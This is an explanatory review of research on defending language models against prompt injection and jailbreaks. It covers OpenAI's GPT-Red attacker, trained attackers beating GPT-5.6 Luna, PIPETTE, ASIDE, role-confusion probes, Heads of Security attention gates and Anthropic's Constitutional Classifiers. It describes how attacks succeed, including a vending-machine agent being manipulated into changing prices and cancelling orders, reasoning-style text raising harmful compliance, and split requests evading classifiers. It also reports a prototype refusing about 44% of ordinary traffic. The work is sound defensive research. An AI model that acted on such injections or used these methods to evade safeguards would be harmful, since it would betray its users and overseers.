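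The researchers measured how often each attack succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back one dataset from each area of work, and the whole area of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the held-out test. The tests are deliberately hard, and Wallace and colleagues say that labelling and grading errors stop any model from reaching 100% on some of them.

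Results were better on scenarios from a public competition held in 2025. GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack, once the researchers corrected one grading mistake. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for similar scenarios, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. OpenAI ran this test without the other safeguards used in its products, so a real attacker would probably do worse.

The improvement does not seem to extend to jailbreaks. OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol about as robust as GPT-5.5 to multi-turn jailbreaks, although the company treats that test as a rough guide. GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks than on injections, and this probably explains the difference, because a defender would improve mainly against the kinds of attack its attacker trained on.

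### What OpenAI's headline figures measure

According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the paper, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%. The target was GPT-5.1, an older model, so these figures show how strong the attacker is but do not measure how well GPT-5.6 resists attack. The scenarios came from an internal copy of the 2025 competition and were not part of GPT-Red's training. Being able to practise on the target explains part of the gap. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human testers when it had to write an attack without testing it, and much better when it could test and revise. In the 2025 test of twelve defences, by contrast, people as a group had beaten the automated search. Wallace and colleagues warn that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

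OpenAI also tested GPT-Red against a system outside its training, an AI agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model of four months earlier. That ratio doesn't show how many attacks still work, since it could describe a fall from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%. In environments held out from training, GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against Sol in an average of 0.05% of attempts. This figure doesn't cover indirect injections, which are the main danger for an agent that reads web pages and email, and Sol had trained on GPT-Red's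 output.

All of these figures are self-reported. OpenAI has good reason to keep GPT-Red internal, since it is a strong attacker, but this means nobody outside the company can repeat the tests. The same applies to OpenAI's statement that the training left the model's normal capabilities unaffected.

### What a 0.05% failure rate means for a persistent attacker

If each attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be

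$$1-(1-0.0005)^{1000}\approx 0.39.$$

An attacker would need about 1,390 attempts for a 50% chance of succeeding and about 6,000 for a 95% chance. A program can easily make that many attempts unless something outside the model detects or limits them. At a 4% success rate, the upper end of what OpenAI reported for GPT-Red's indirect injections, the attacker would need 17 attempts for a 50% chance and 74 for a 95% chance.

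The assumption of independence matters because 0.05% is an average over many scenarios. Suppose 99 out of 100 scenarios were completely safe and attempts on the remaining one succeeded 5% of the time. The average would still be 0.05%. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts on one scenario chosen at random would have only about a 1% chance of success, while one who knew the weak scenario would have a 95% chance after about 60 attempts. To judge the risk in a product, a developer would need the failure rates for that product's scenarios as well as the average.

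### An independently trained attacker against GPT-5.6 Luna

A model that resists the attacker it trained against may still be vulnerable to a different one. Shilov, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Heads of Security* (October 2026), a paper on the defence covered in the next section. They used RL-Hammer, a published method, to train an attacker against GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in the GPT-5.6 family. The attacker was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Without access to Luna's weights, it learned through reinforcement learning to turn an attacker's goal into an injection that worked on Luna.

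They then tested the attacker on goals it had not seen in training, taken from InjecAgent, the benchmark of tool-calling agents. The attack success rate is the share of these goals that the attacker achieved.

| Attack on GPT-5.6 Luna | Success rate |
|---|---|
| InjecAgent's static attacks | 0% |
| Attackers trained on versions of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model | 1% to 6% |
| Attacker trained on Luna | 36% |

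The 36% isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 0.05%, because Luna is a different model from Sol, the benchmark is different, and these were indirect injections. In OpenAI's own tests on known attacks, however, Luna resisted 89.7% of the stronger search and function-calling attacks, only slightly below Sol's 91.0%. Luna is therefore less likely to be just a weak member of the family, but Sol could still do much better against an attacker trained on it.

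In the table, Luna resisted all of the fixed attacks and nearly all of those developed on other models. It failed often only when the attacker had been trained on Luna itself. Luna's own training probably helped, because the same method reached 95% against GPT-OSS-20B when Shilov and colleagues trained the attacker on that model. The two models differ in many other ways, however. Still, the result shows that an attacker with far fewer resources than OpenAI can find injections that work on a GPT-5.6 model, as long as it can query the model often enough.

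### When more attacks make worse training data

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that collecting more attacks can fail to close such gaps if the new attacks resemble the old ones. He, Wang and colleagues ran two published attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, each against two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 560 practice tasks. They kept every successful attack and trained the models on each collection in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to copy the actions it takes when no attack is present. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

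They then tested the trained agents on 40 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, using one static attack and two adaptive searches, none of which had appeared in training. An attack's success rate is the share of the 40 tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, and the table gives the highest of the three rates for each agent. The last column is for the researchers' own generator, PIPETTE.

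| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks collected on Qwen | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Attacks collected on Llama | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Llama, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |

In three of the four comparisons, agents trained on PISmith's larger collections of attacks were more vulnerable than agents trained on RL-Hammer's smaller ones. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) described this result as more training data making agents easier to hijack. That is true only relative to agents trained on the smaller collections. The study does not show that training on more attacks is worse than not training at all.

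The evidence is also weak. The 47.5% and 27.5% rates are 19 and 11 tasks out of 40, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in ten. The other three comparisons differ by only one or two tasks. The researchers picked tasks on which static attacks already worked against the undefended Qwen model, so the rates are higher than they would be on ordinary tasks.

He and colleagues attribute the result partly to mode collapse. Once a generator finds a strategy that works, it can keep earning rewards by reusing it on new tasks. Both published generators have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure variety by differences in wording, which a generator can produce by rephrasing the same attack. An agent trained on thousands of such attacks may learn to resist only a few strategies.

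PIPETTE rewards new strategies instead. A language model describes how each successful attack works, leaving out details such as names and account numbers, and a program reduces these descriptions to a small set of basic strategies. Another language model then scores from 0 to 1 how well the known strategies explain a new attack. If $s$ is 1 when the attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, and $E$ is this score, the generator earns an extra reward of

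$$r=s\,(1-E).$$

A successful attack gets a reward of only 0.1 if the known strategies explain it almost completely ($E=0.9$), and 0.8 if they barely explain it ($E=0.2$). A failed attack gets no reward however original it is, so the generator can't gain by writing nonsense.

The same score also measures how well each collection covers attacks from elsewhere. On a set of unseen attacks against Qwen, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. PIPETTE's collections were also the largest and gave the most robust agents in all four comparisons, so a large collection doesn't in itself make agents less robust. However, nobody has checked the scores against human judgement, and He and colleagues don't claim that a lack of variety explains the whole difference.

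Their full method adds a second stage, in which the agent learns to check that each action serves the user's request. On the 40 difficult tasks, the full method reduced the success rate of the stronger of the two adaptive searches from 92.5% to 10.0% on GPT-OSS-20B and from 70.0% to 5.0% on Qwen3.6 27B. Without an attack, the agents completed almost as many tasks as before. These results on open models support OpenAI's general claim that training against an automated attacker works. However, the searches made only about 250 attempts per task, and a more persistent attacker might do better.

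OpenAI's use of several defenders addresses the same problem of repetition. The company's evidence that GPT-Red's attacks are varied comes from reading them and seeing that they don't always transfer between models. Neither measures how many distinct strategies GPT-5.6 met in training. PIPETTE also collects its attacks from a model that hasn't yet had the defensive training, a weakness that GPT-5.6's training may share. He and colleagues acknowledge that a single pass of this kind can't reveal weaknesses that appear only in the hardened model. Finding those requires another round of attacks on the finished model, like the attacks Shilov and colleagues carried out on Luna.

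## Heads of Security: separating trusted from untrusted text inside the network

The training methods covered so far don't change the network's structure, so only the markers around a passage indicate where it came from. Several research groups have instead changed the network so that every token is labeled with its source. The most recent of these designs, Heads of Security (October 2026), uses the labels to control how strongly each part of the network draws on untrusted text.

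### Labelling every token with its source

*Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out two weaknesses of delimiters. Only a few tokens mark the source of the text, so their effect may fade in a long document. An attacker who learns what the delimiters look like may also be able to imitate them. StruQ's filter removes exact copies, but not everything a model might mistake for a delimiter.

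The application knows whether a passage came from the user or from a web page, and it passes this to the network as a label, a separate number for each token. Because the label isn't part of the text, nothing an attacker writes on the page can change it. The fix for SQL injection similarly keeps data separate from commands, but a database handles data by fixed rules, while a network has to learn what the label means. An attacker may therefore still find wording that the model follows despite the label.

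The design by Wu and colleagues turns the label into a vector, which depends only on the source, and adds it to the token's usual vector, called its embedding:

$$e_s=E^{\text{tok}}[x_s]+E^{\text{seg}}[h_s].$$

At position $s$, $x_s$ is the token and $h_s$ is its source: the system message, the user, outside data or the model's own output. The network has only four new vectors, which are trained along with its other weights during fine-tuning.

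Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on ordinary instructions and measured how often it ignored four kinds of injection. On average, the version with delimiters resisted 50.6% of the attacks and the version with segment vectors resisted 66.4%. When the training data also contained injections, both versions resisted more than 99% of similar attacks. When attacks added text at both the beginning and the end of the data, the delimiter version resisted 82.9% and the segment-vector version 90.3%. All of these attacks were fixed in advance, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers limited protection against adaptive ones.

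*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) marks data by rotating its embeddings. It splits each data token's embedding into pairs of numbers and turns every pair by 90 degrees, so that $(a,b)$ becomes $(-b,a)$. For example, (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3), which has the same length and is perpendicular to the original. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings, so a word's input vector in a document is perpendicular to its input vector in an instruction. The rotation is fixed and adds no weights, but the model needs fine-tuning before it can process rotated text properly.

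Zverev and colleagues trained six open models this way on about 52,000 examples, none of which contained an attack. On a benchmark of injections in ordinary text, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% with delimiters to 4.9% with ASIDE. On one set of attacks based on StruQ's tests, the average fell from 45% to 36%, but results varied widely between models. The rate fell from 45.3% to 7.6% on Qwen3 8B and rose from 45.3% to 50.2% on Llama 2 7B. Segment vectors did little better than delimiters in these tests, although their developers had reported better results.

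Two further experiments examined what the rotation does inside Llama 3.1 8B. A simple classifier could separate instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly right after the embedding step, both with ASIDE and with segment vectors. In later layers, the separation with segment vectors fell to about the level of an ordinary model, while ASIDE kept the highest separation. The researchers then took a model trained with ASIDE and gave the injected text unrotated embeddings, as if it were an instruction. The model followed almost twice as many injections, so the rotation itself must provide part of the protection. (A later section covers a proof about models in which instructions and data share the same embeddings.)

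### Role confusion

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that the usual markers, or tags, fail because a model's internal representation of a passage's role, such as user or tool, depends more on how the text sounds than on the tags around it. If a command on a web page reads like something a user would write, the model represents it as coming from the user, and the command gains the user's authority.

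To measure this, they built role probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. They took passages of ordinary web text and made five versions of each, one wrapped in the tags for each role: system, user, the model's private reasoning, its answer, and tool output. The wording was identical across versions, so a probe could learn only the effect of the tags.

They then applied the probes to real conversations. When they put users' messages inside tool tags, as happens in an indirect injection, the probes on four open models still gave the user role a probability of 76% to 88%, and the tool role no more than 20%. Tags made almost no difference in a case study on GPT-OSS-20B, where passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% for the reasoning role with the right tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% inside user tags.

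The models' behaviour shows the same confusion. Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of a set of harmful requests when the requests came alone or with standard jailbreaks. When an automated attack added text in the style of the model's own reasoning, the GPT-5 models complied with 17% to 52%, and the other three with more than 80%. Rewriting the same arguments in a different style cut average compliance from 61% to 10%.

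Ye and colleagues also tried 1,000 times to get an agent to leak a file, using the same command each time and varying the text around it. The success rate was 2% in the group of attempts where the command's probe scores were least like those of user text, and 70% in the group where they were most like those of user text.

This is good evidence that the probes measure something relevant, but it doesn't fully establish the cause. The text around the command might have influenced the model in other ways while also raising the probe's score, although the link remained when the researchers controlled for the text's claimed role. They probed four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) reports an exploratory reuse of the method on Qwen and Gemma models, with scores between 0.63 and 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and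 1 is perfect separation. That test measured how much the untrusted text resembled a system message, so it isn't a direct replication.

If the account is right, a label that can't be forged solves only part of the problem, because the suspicious style is still in the text and the label has to outweigh it in every layer that determines what the model does.

### Two untested designs

One way to give a label more force is to put a gate between the untrusted text and the rest of the network. Goertzel and Yibelo (2025), in *PICO*, propose encoding the system prompt $S$ and the user's input $U$ in separate branches and blending the results:

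$$F(S,U)=\alpha\,E_S(S)+(1-\alpha)\,E_U(U).$$

The gate $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and should approach 1 when the input is an attack. If the two encodings are always at most $G$ apart, the blend stays within $(1-\alpha)G$ of the trusted encoding. With $G=10$ and $\alpha=0.99$, for example, an attack could move the blend at most 0.1 from the trusted encoding.

The algebra is correct, but it assumes that the gate can already detect attacks, which is the difficult part. A high gate also removes nearly all of the user's input, including any legitimate request in it. Goertzel and Yibelo illustrate the design with hypothetical cases.

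*Countermind* (Schwarz, 2025) proposes a system with several layers. One validates and wraps every input before the model reads it, and another restricts which groups of internal concepts the model can use for a given request. The paper sets out a plan for evaluating the system but reports no results, so neither layer can be compared with segment vectors or ASIDE on test performance.

### How Heads of Security works

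Heads of Security also uses gates, with thousands in the network, each with its own setting. The gates respond only to the label, so they don't have to detect an attack.

Each layer of a transformer runs several copies of the attention operation in parallel. Each copy, called an attention head, has its own queries, keys and values. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each. Heads tend to specialise, and previous research found some that copy text from earlier in the input and others that matter for following instructions. During a prompt injection, some heads shift their attention from the user's instruction to the injected one. Shilov and colleagues therefore wanted to weaken the connection between untrusted text and the heads that follow instructions, while letting other heads read the same text for its content.

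The application assigns every token to one of three channels:

- The trusted channel holds the system message, the user's messages and the model's own output.
- The untrusted channel usually holds the results of tools.
- The template channel holds the markers between messages.

Developers can draw the boundary elsewhere, for example by marking a document inside the user's message as untrusted.

Each head has one gate for every pair of channels. The first channel in the pair is that of the token at the current position, and the second is that of the token it attends to. Write $c_t$ for the channel of the token at position $t$ and $g$ for the learned number behind each gate. The gate itself is $\sigma(g)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the section on SecAlign, so it always lies between 0 and 1. The attention weight from the first section becomes

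$$\tilde a_{ts}=\frac{\sigma(g_{c_t,c_s})\,\exp(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r\le t}\sigma(g_{c_t,c_r})\,\exp(q_t\cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}.$$

Shilov and colleagues write the same thing as a softmax (the function that turns scores into weights) with $\log\sigma(g)$ added to each score. The two forms are equivalent because $\exp(\log\sigma(g))=\sigma(g)$.

Three channels form nine pairs, so Llama 3.3 70B needs $80\times 64\times 9=46{,}080$ gates. Meta-SecAlign trains 349 million parameters for the same model. Shilov and colleagues trained the gates on the same kind of preference pairs as SecAlign and left every original weight unchanged.

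### A two-token example

Suppose a head compares one trusted token with one untrusted token. The table shows how the gates change the weights.

| Scores | Trusted gate | Untrusted gate | Weight on trusted token | Weight on untrusted token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Equal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Untrusted higher by 2.3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Equal | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

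In the second row, the weights are $1/(1+0.1)\approx0.91$ and $0.1/(1+0.1)\approx0.09$, so the untrusted token has much less influence than before. (A gate can't reach exactly 1, but only the ratio between gates matters.) In the third row, the untrusted token's score is higher by 2.3, which cancels the gate because $\exp(2.3)\approx10$. The gates therefore reduce the influence of untrusted text but don't block it.

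A gate of exactly zero would block attention completely. Transformers already use one to stop a token from attending to later tokens. But if every head had a zero gate for untrusted text, the model couldn't read a document it was supposed to summarise.

The last row explains why the gates do little harm to ordinary use. When all tokens share a channel, the gates cancel and the Llama model computes what it did before. Real conversations also contain template tokens, so the match is close but not exact.

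The model's own output counts as trusted, even when it draws on untrusted text. If an injection influences what the model writes, later steps process that output through the gates for trusted text. CaMeL is stricter because it applies a value's tags to everything derived from that value.

### Why each head needs its own gates

A simpler design would reduce attention to untrusted text by the same amount in every head. Shilov and colleagues tested this on GPT-OSS-20B with AgentDojo. The percentages in the first column give the strength of untrusted tokens relative to all others, before the attention weights are rescaled to sum to 1.

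| Strength of untrusted tokens | User tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (undefended) | 53.6% | 23.8% |
| 24% in every head | 60.8% | 11.1% |
| 9% in every head | 50.8% | 1.5% |
| 4% in every head | 22.6% | under 0.4% |
| Learned separately for each head | 59.6% | 1.1% |

Uniform suppression can stop nearly all of these attacks, but suppression that strong keeps the agent from using its tools' results well enough to do its work. The learned gates stop about as many attacks and keep the agent useful. Most of the gates shift attention away from untrusted text, though some shift it towards that text.

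Those exceptions seem to help the model notice injections. In a test where GPT-OSS-20B had to summarise emails and flag any planted instructions, the undefended model flagged 11.0% of them. With only the exceptional gates on, it flagged 28.2%, and with all the gates on, as in normal use, it flagged 3.1%. The full defence therefore made the model worse at warning the user about attacks. All versions sent the attacker's email less than 1% of the time, so the attacks in this test were weak.

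Results from the role probes developed by Ye and colleagues fit the intended mechanism. With the gates, GPT-OSS-20B represented tool results much more reliably as tool results and injected commands less like user text. This supports the role-confusion account, but it doesn't prove that better role recognition caused the lower attack rates.

### Results against adaptive attackers and in tool use

Shilov and colleagues compared their method with the Meta-SecAlign training recipe. For Llama 3.3 70B they used the version Meta-SecAlign's developers released, and for GPT-OSS-20B they trained one themselves. The black-box attacker was RL-Hammer, the trained attacker from the last section, and the table gives the highest success rate of any attacker they trained. The white-box rows give the computation per case at which the attack had succeeded on half of the cases.

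| | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign recipe | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, black-box attack success | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama, black-box attack success | 99% | 82% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS, white-box operations, AgentDojo | 2.2–2.3 × 10¹⁶ | 2.2–2.3 × 10¹⁶ | 6 × 10¹⁶ |
| GPT-OSS, white-box operations, InjecAgent | 0.85–0.95 × 10¹⁶ | 0.85–0.95 × 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Llama, AgentDojo tasks completed | 53.7% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
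| Llama, AgentDojo attack success | 23.1% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Llama, AgentDyn tasks completed | 33.7% | 41.7% | 18.3% |
| Llama, AgentDyn attack success | 18.5% | 5.4% | 1.4% |

The black-box results are the most impressive. The 10% attack success rate on GPT-OSS-20B is below the 36% that the same team measured on GPT-5.6 Luna. But the attacker trained directly against the gates was not the most successful against them. On GPT-OSS-20B it succeeded only 3% of the time, while the attacker trained against the SecAlign version succeeded 10% of the time.

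Shilov and colleagues suggest that the first attacker succeeded too rarely in training to learn much. Only 3.2% of its training attempts worked, compared with 80.2% for the attacker trained against SecAlign. The low rates may therefore reflect the limits of this way of training attackers as much as the strength of the defence. An attacker that began with a better strategy might have learned more.

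The white-box tests show that attacks can succeed against the gates. GPT-5.6 Sol refined a published attack program over 50 rounds, targeting GPT-OSS-20B with the gates. The researchers then ran the refined program on 100 cases from each of two benchmarks. Its success rate passed 50% on both, using about three times the computation it needed against the other two models. Because the program was built to defeat the gates, more efficient attacks on the other two models may exist, so the true gap in computation could be wider.

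Needing three times as much computation is still a modest obstacle for an attacker. An H100, a common data-centre processor, can perform about $10^{15}$ operations per second at its peak, so $6\times10^{16}$ operations take minutes. The attacker also needs the model's weights, which anyone can download if the model is open but a company can otherwise keep private.

Results on tool use are mixed. On AgentDojo, the gates cut the attack success rate from 23.1% to 0.9%, and the Llama agent completed slightly more tasks than it did without them. On AgentDyn, a benchmark meant to test whether defences are practical in realistic, changing environments, the gates reduced the share of tasks it completed from 33.7% to 18.3%. A developer would probably not accept a loss of that size. GPT-OSS-20B showed no such loss. Under attack, a version with gates completed 50.2% of AgentDyn tasks, compared with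 47.3% for the undefended model.

All the figures in this comparison come from Heads of Security's own tests, and other teams may get different results. For example, Meta-SecAlign's developers reported that it completed 84.5% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 67.0% here.

### What SecAlign and ASIDE lose on unfamiliar formats

The comparison also revealed losses that earlier tests of SecAlign had missed. Shilov and colleagues used few-shot prompts, which put a few solved examples before the real question to show the model what kind of answer is wanted. They marked everything in these prompts as trusted, so a perfect defence would have changed nothing. The comparison includes ASIDE only for GPT-OSS-20B. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam questions.

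| Accuracy | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign recipe | ASIDE | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Pro, no examples | 72.0% | 71.6% | 71.7% | 72.3% |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Pro, five examples | 68.3% | 59.4% | 52.1% | 67.2% |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU, five examples | 82.3% | 54.4% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| Llama, MMLU-Pro, five examples | 56.3% | 16.1% | – | 54.8% |
| Llama, GSM8K, no examples | 93.0% | 92.2% | – | 92.9% |
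| Llama, GSM8K, one example | 93.7% | 2.0% | – | 93.2% |

Meta-SecAlign retained its mathematical ability, but it often answered one of the solved examples instead of the final question. When the researchers put each example in a separate turn of the conversation, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro with five examples rose from 16.1% to 54.0%.

Meta-SecAlign had a related problem in conversations with several turns. In one, the user asked about food in Thailand, then asked how to prepare the food named in an attached piece of data, which was chocolate chip cookies. Meta-SecAlign gave a recipe for pad thai. When the user next asked why it's a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie, the model brought up pad thai again. Across 100 three-turn conversations, it carried out the instruction only 43% of the time when the data came in the second turn, while the undefended model and the one with gates stayed close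 to 100%.

Each of SecAlign's training examples contains a single legitimate instruction, so a model that always answered the first request would fit them perfectly. Meta-SecAlign's developers had removed one shortcut, ignoring the last sentence, but always answering the first request looks like another. Shilov and colleagues think more varied training data might fix this problem.

The gates were trained on the same data but avoided the problem, largely because they can change so little. They have settings for channels but none for the order of requests, and they have almost nothing to act on in a fully trusted prompt. The good few-shot results therefore come mostly from the design.

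ASIDE had a different problem with agents. When there was no attack, GPT-OSS-20B with ASIDE completed only 9 of 95 AgentDojo tasks (about 9%), while the undefended model completed about 63%. In 79 tasks, the ASIDE model never got a result from a tool. For example, it might write that it was fetching a to-do list and then stop.

No untrusted text had entered the input at that point, so there was nothing to rotate, and the damage must have come from how fine-tuning changed the weights. The rotation seems to have caused those changes. A lighter form of fine-tuning left the model completing 64.2% of tasks when run without the rotation, but only 8.4% when run with it on the same data.

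Zverev and colleagues designed ASIDE for single exchanges, so the Heads of Security team had to adapt it to a model that reasons and calls tools. They tried eight versions, and none completed more than 11% of the tasks. Three members of the team had also worked on ASIDE, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the failure. Training that included tool calls might still fix the problem.

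### A boundary the application must draw

The gates enforce a boundary between instructions and data, but the application's developer has to decide where that boundary lies. This is easy for an assistant that summarises web pages, but harder for an agent that installs a software package by following the instructions that come with it. If the developer marks those instructions as untrusted, the agent may not follow them, but if the developer marks them as trusted, the gates offer no protection against an attack hidden in them.

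The gates don't specifically defend against jailbreaks, because the user's messages are in the trusted channel. Shilov and colleagues present the method as one part of a wider defence. It could complement CaMeL, which can't stop an injection that only slants the wording of a summary. The gates affect how the model processes the page, so they may reduce such influence too.

The method also depends on the model calculating a separate attention weight for each earlier token, because the gates multiply those weights. Some newer architectures use linear attention, which saves computation by not calculating them, so they would need a different mechanism.

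## Constitutional Classifiers: learned filters and probes around a model

The gates in Heads of Security are not designed to stop jailbreaks, which need other defences. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, guards against the most dangerous jailbreaks with Constitutional Classifiers, separate networks that read the conversation and stop it if it turns to forbidden content. These classifiers cover a few topics, originally chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic relies on the model's own training for everything else.

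The small injection detectors in the 2025 test of twelve defences look for text that resembles an attack, which an attacker can reword at will. Anthropic's classifiers look for dangerous content, which an attacker has less freedom to reword because the answer has to contain the information in a usable form.

### Training data from a written list

Sharma, Tong and colleagues described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It starts from a constitution, a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemistry, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted list is essential for limiting over-refusal because it shows the classifier where a dangerous topic ends.

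A language model without safety training then writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. A second model removes any refusals. To get more examples, the researchers translate and paraphrase these, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and add attacks from an automated red-teaming program. Contractors supply ordinary harmless questions. To cover a new danger, a developer can edit the list and generate new data without waiting for real examples of misuse.

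Sharma and colleagues used this data to fine-tune two language models as classifiers. One reads the user's input, and the other reads the answer while the guarded model is still writing it, because chat users expect to see text as it is produced. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if this estimate passes a threshold.

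Let $y$ be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and let $p_t$ be the estimate after token $t$. The training loss for an answer of $T$ tokens is

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(y,p_t),\qquad \ell(y,p)=-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. It keeps the network close to a working language model, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The second term penalizes every estimate that is far from the true label.

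Early in training, $p_t$ is $\sigma(z_t)$, where $z_t$ is the classifier's raw score, or logit, at token $t$. In use, however, a single high score ends the answer, so training gradually shifts $p_t$ towards the highest estimate so far, $\max_{s\le t}\sigma(z_s)$. Starting with the maximum would make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would affect the weights.

### The 2025 bug bounty

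To test a prototype, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws. It invited 405 people, and about 183 took an active part. Participants were given ten forbidden questions about weapons and looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions on a topic. They could earn up to $15,000 for a report. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

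A language model graded each answer against a list of key points from an unguarded model's answers, and an answer passed if it earned at least half of the unguarded model's score. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When the grading required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report passed on more than five questions, and no person passed on more than six even with all their reports combined.

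Many of the highest-scoring reports did well partly by exploiting the grader. Their answers collected points through length without being especially useful, or addressed a much more innocent version of the question. The scores therefore probably overstate how much the model leaked.

However, this result is seriously limited because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Like PIGuard, it probably stopped some attacks by accident.

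Willison objected to the goal itself, because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. The case for the stricter goal depends on who the attacker is. In a May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic expected the people it was most worried about to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Sharma and colleagues add that a novice can't check the answers, so the jailbreak has to work reliably.

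They illustrate this with a simple model in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a multi-step process. If the process had ten steps and required a detailed answer at every one, the attacker would succeed with probability $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't fill the gaps from other sources. The argument is reasonable for a novice trying to make a weapon, but much weaker where a single good answer is enough to cause harm, as with working code for breaking into a computer.

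### What the first version cost

Sharma and colleagues then trained classifiers that needed less computation, using a longer list of permitted content, and narrowed the forbidden topics to chemical weapons. In a static evaluation, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with these classifiers. The share of ordinary conversations that ended in a refusal rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the system needed 23.7% more computation than the unguarded model. People usually quote these figures for the first version, but they weren't measured on the prototype that withstood the bug bounty.

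The 0.38-point rise amounts to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post on the paper, describes it as not statistically significant. The narrow topic also helped keep false positives low. With the prototype's broader list, the improved classifiers had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

In February 2025, Anthropic put online a version designed to block questions about chemical weapons and invited the public to attack it for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. The test was easier than a real attack because an automated grader told participants when an answer was good enough, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all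 week, though it could have updated them in a real product.

### Why rare harm makes false alarms so important

A small false-positive rate can still produce far more false alarms than true ones, because almost nobody who talks to an assistant is trying to build a weapon. If 20 exchanges in a million are harmful, a classifier that catches 90% of them with a false-positive rate of 0.1% will flag 18 harmful exchanges and about 1,000 harmless ones.

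| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful exchanges | 18 | 2 |
| 999,980 harmless exchanges | about 1,000 | about 998,980 |

Fewer than 2% of the flags are correct ($18/1{,}018\approx1.8\%$). Perfect detection would add only two true flags, while halving the false-positive rate would remove about 500 false ones. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0018%.

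These numbers limit what a developer can do with a flag. Most users will tolerate one blocked answer, but closing the account behind every flag would punish about 55 innocent people for each guilty one.

### Reading the question and the answer together

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the second version in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their further tests of the earlier design had found two kinds of attack that often succeeded. In one, the attacker scattered pieces of a harmful request through harmless text. In the other, the model disguised its answer. Both worked because one classifier checked only the input and the other checked only the output, and either could look harmless by itself.

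Such attacks also tend to make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions under normal conditions, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of this general type. Cunningham and colleagues find little reassurance in this, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

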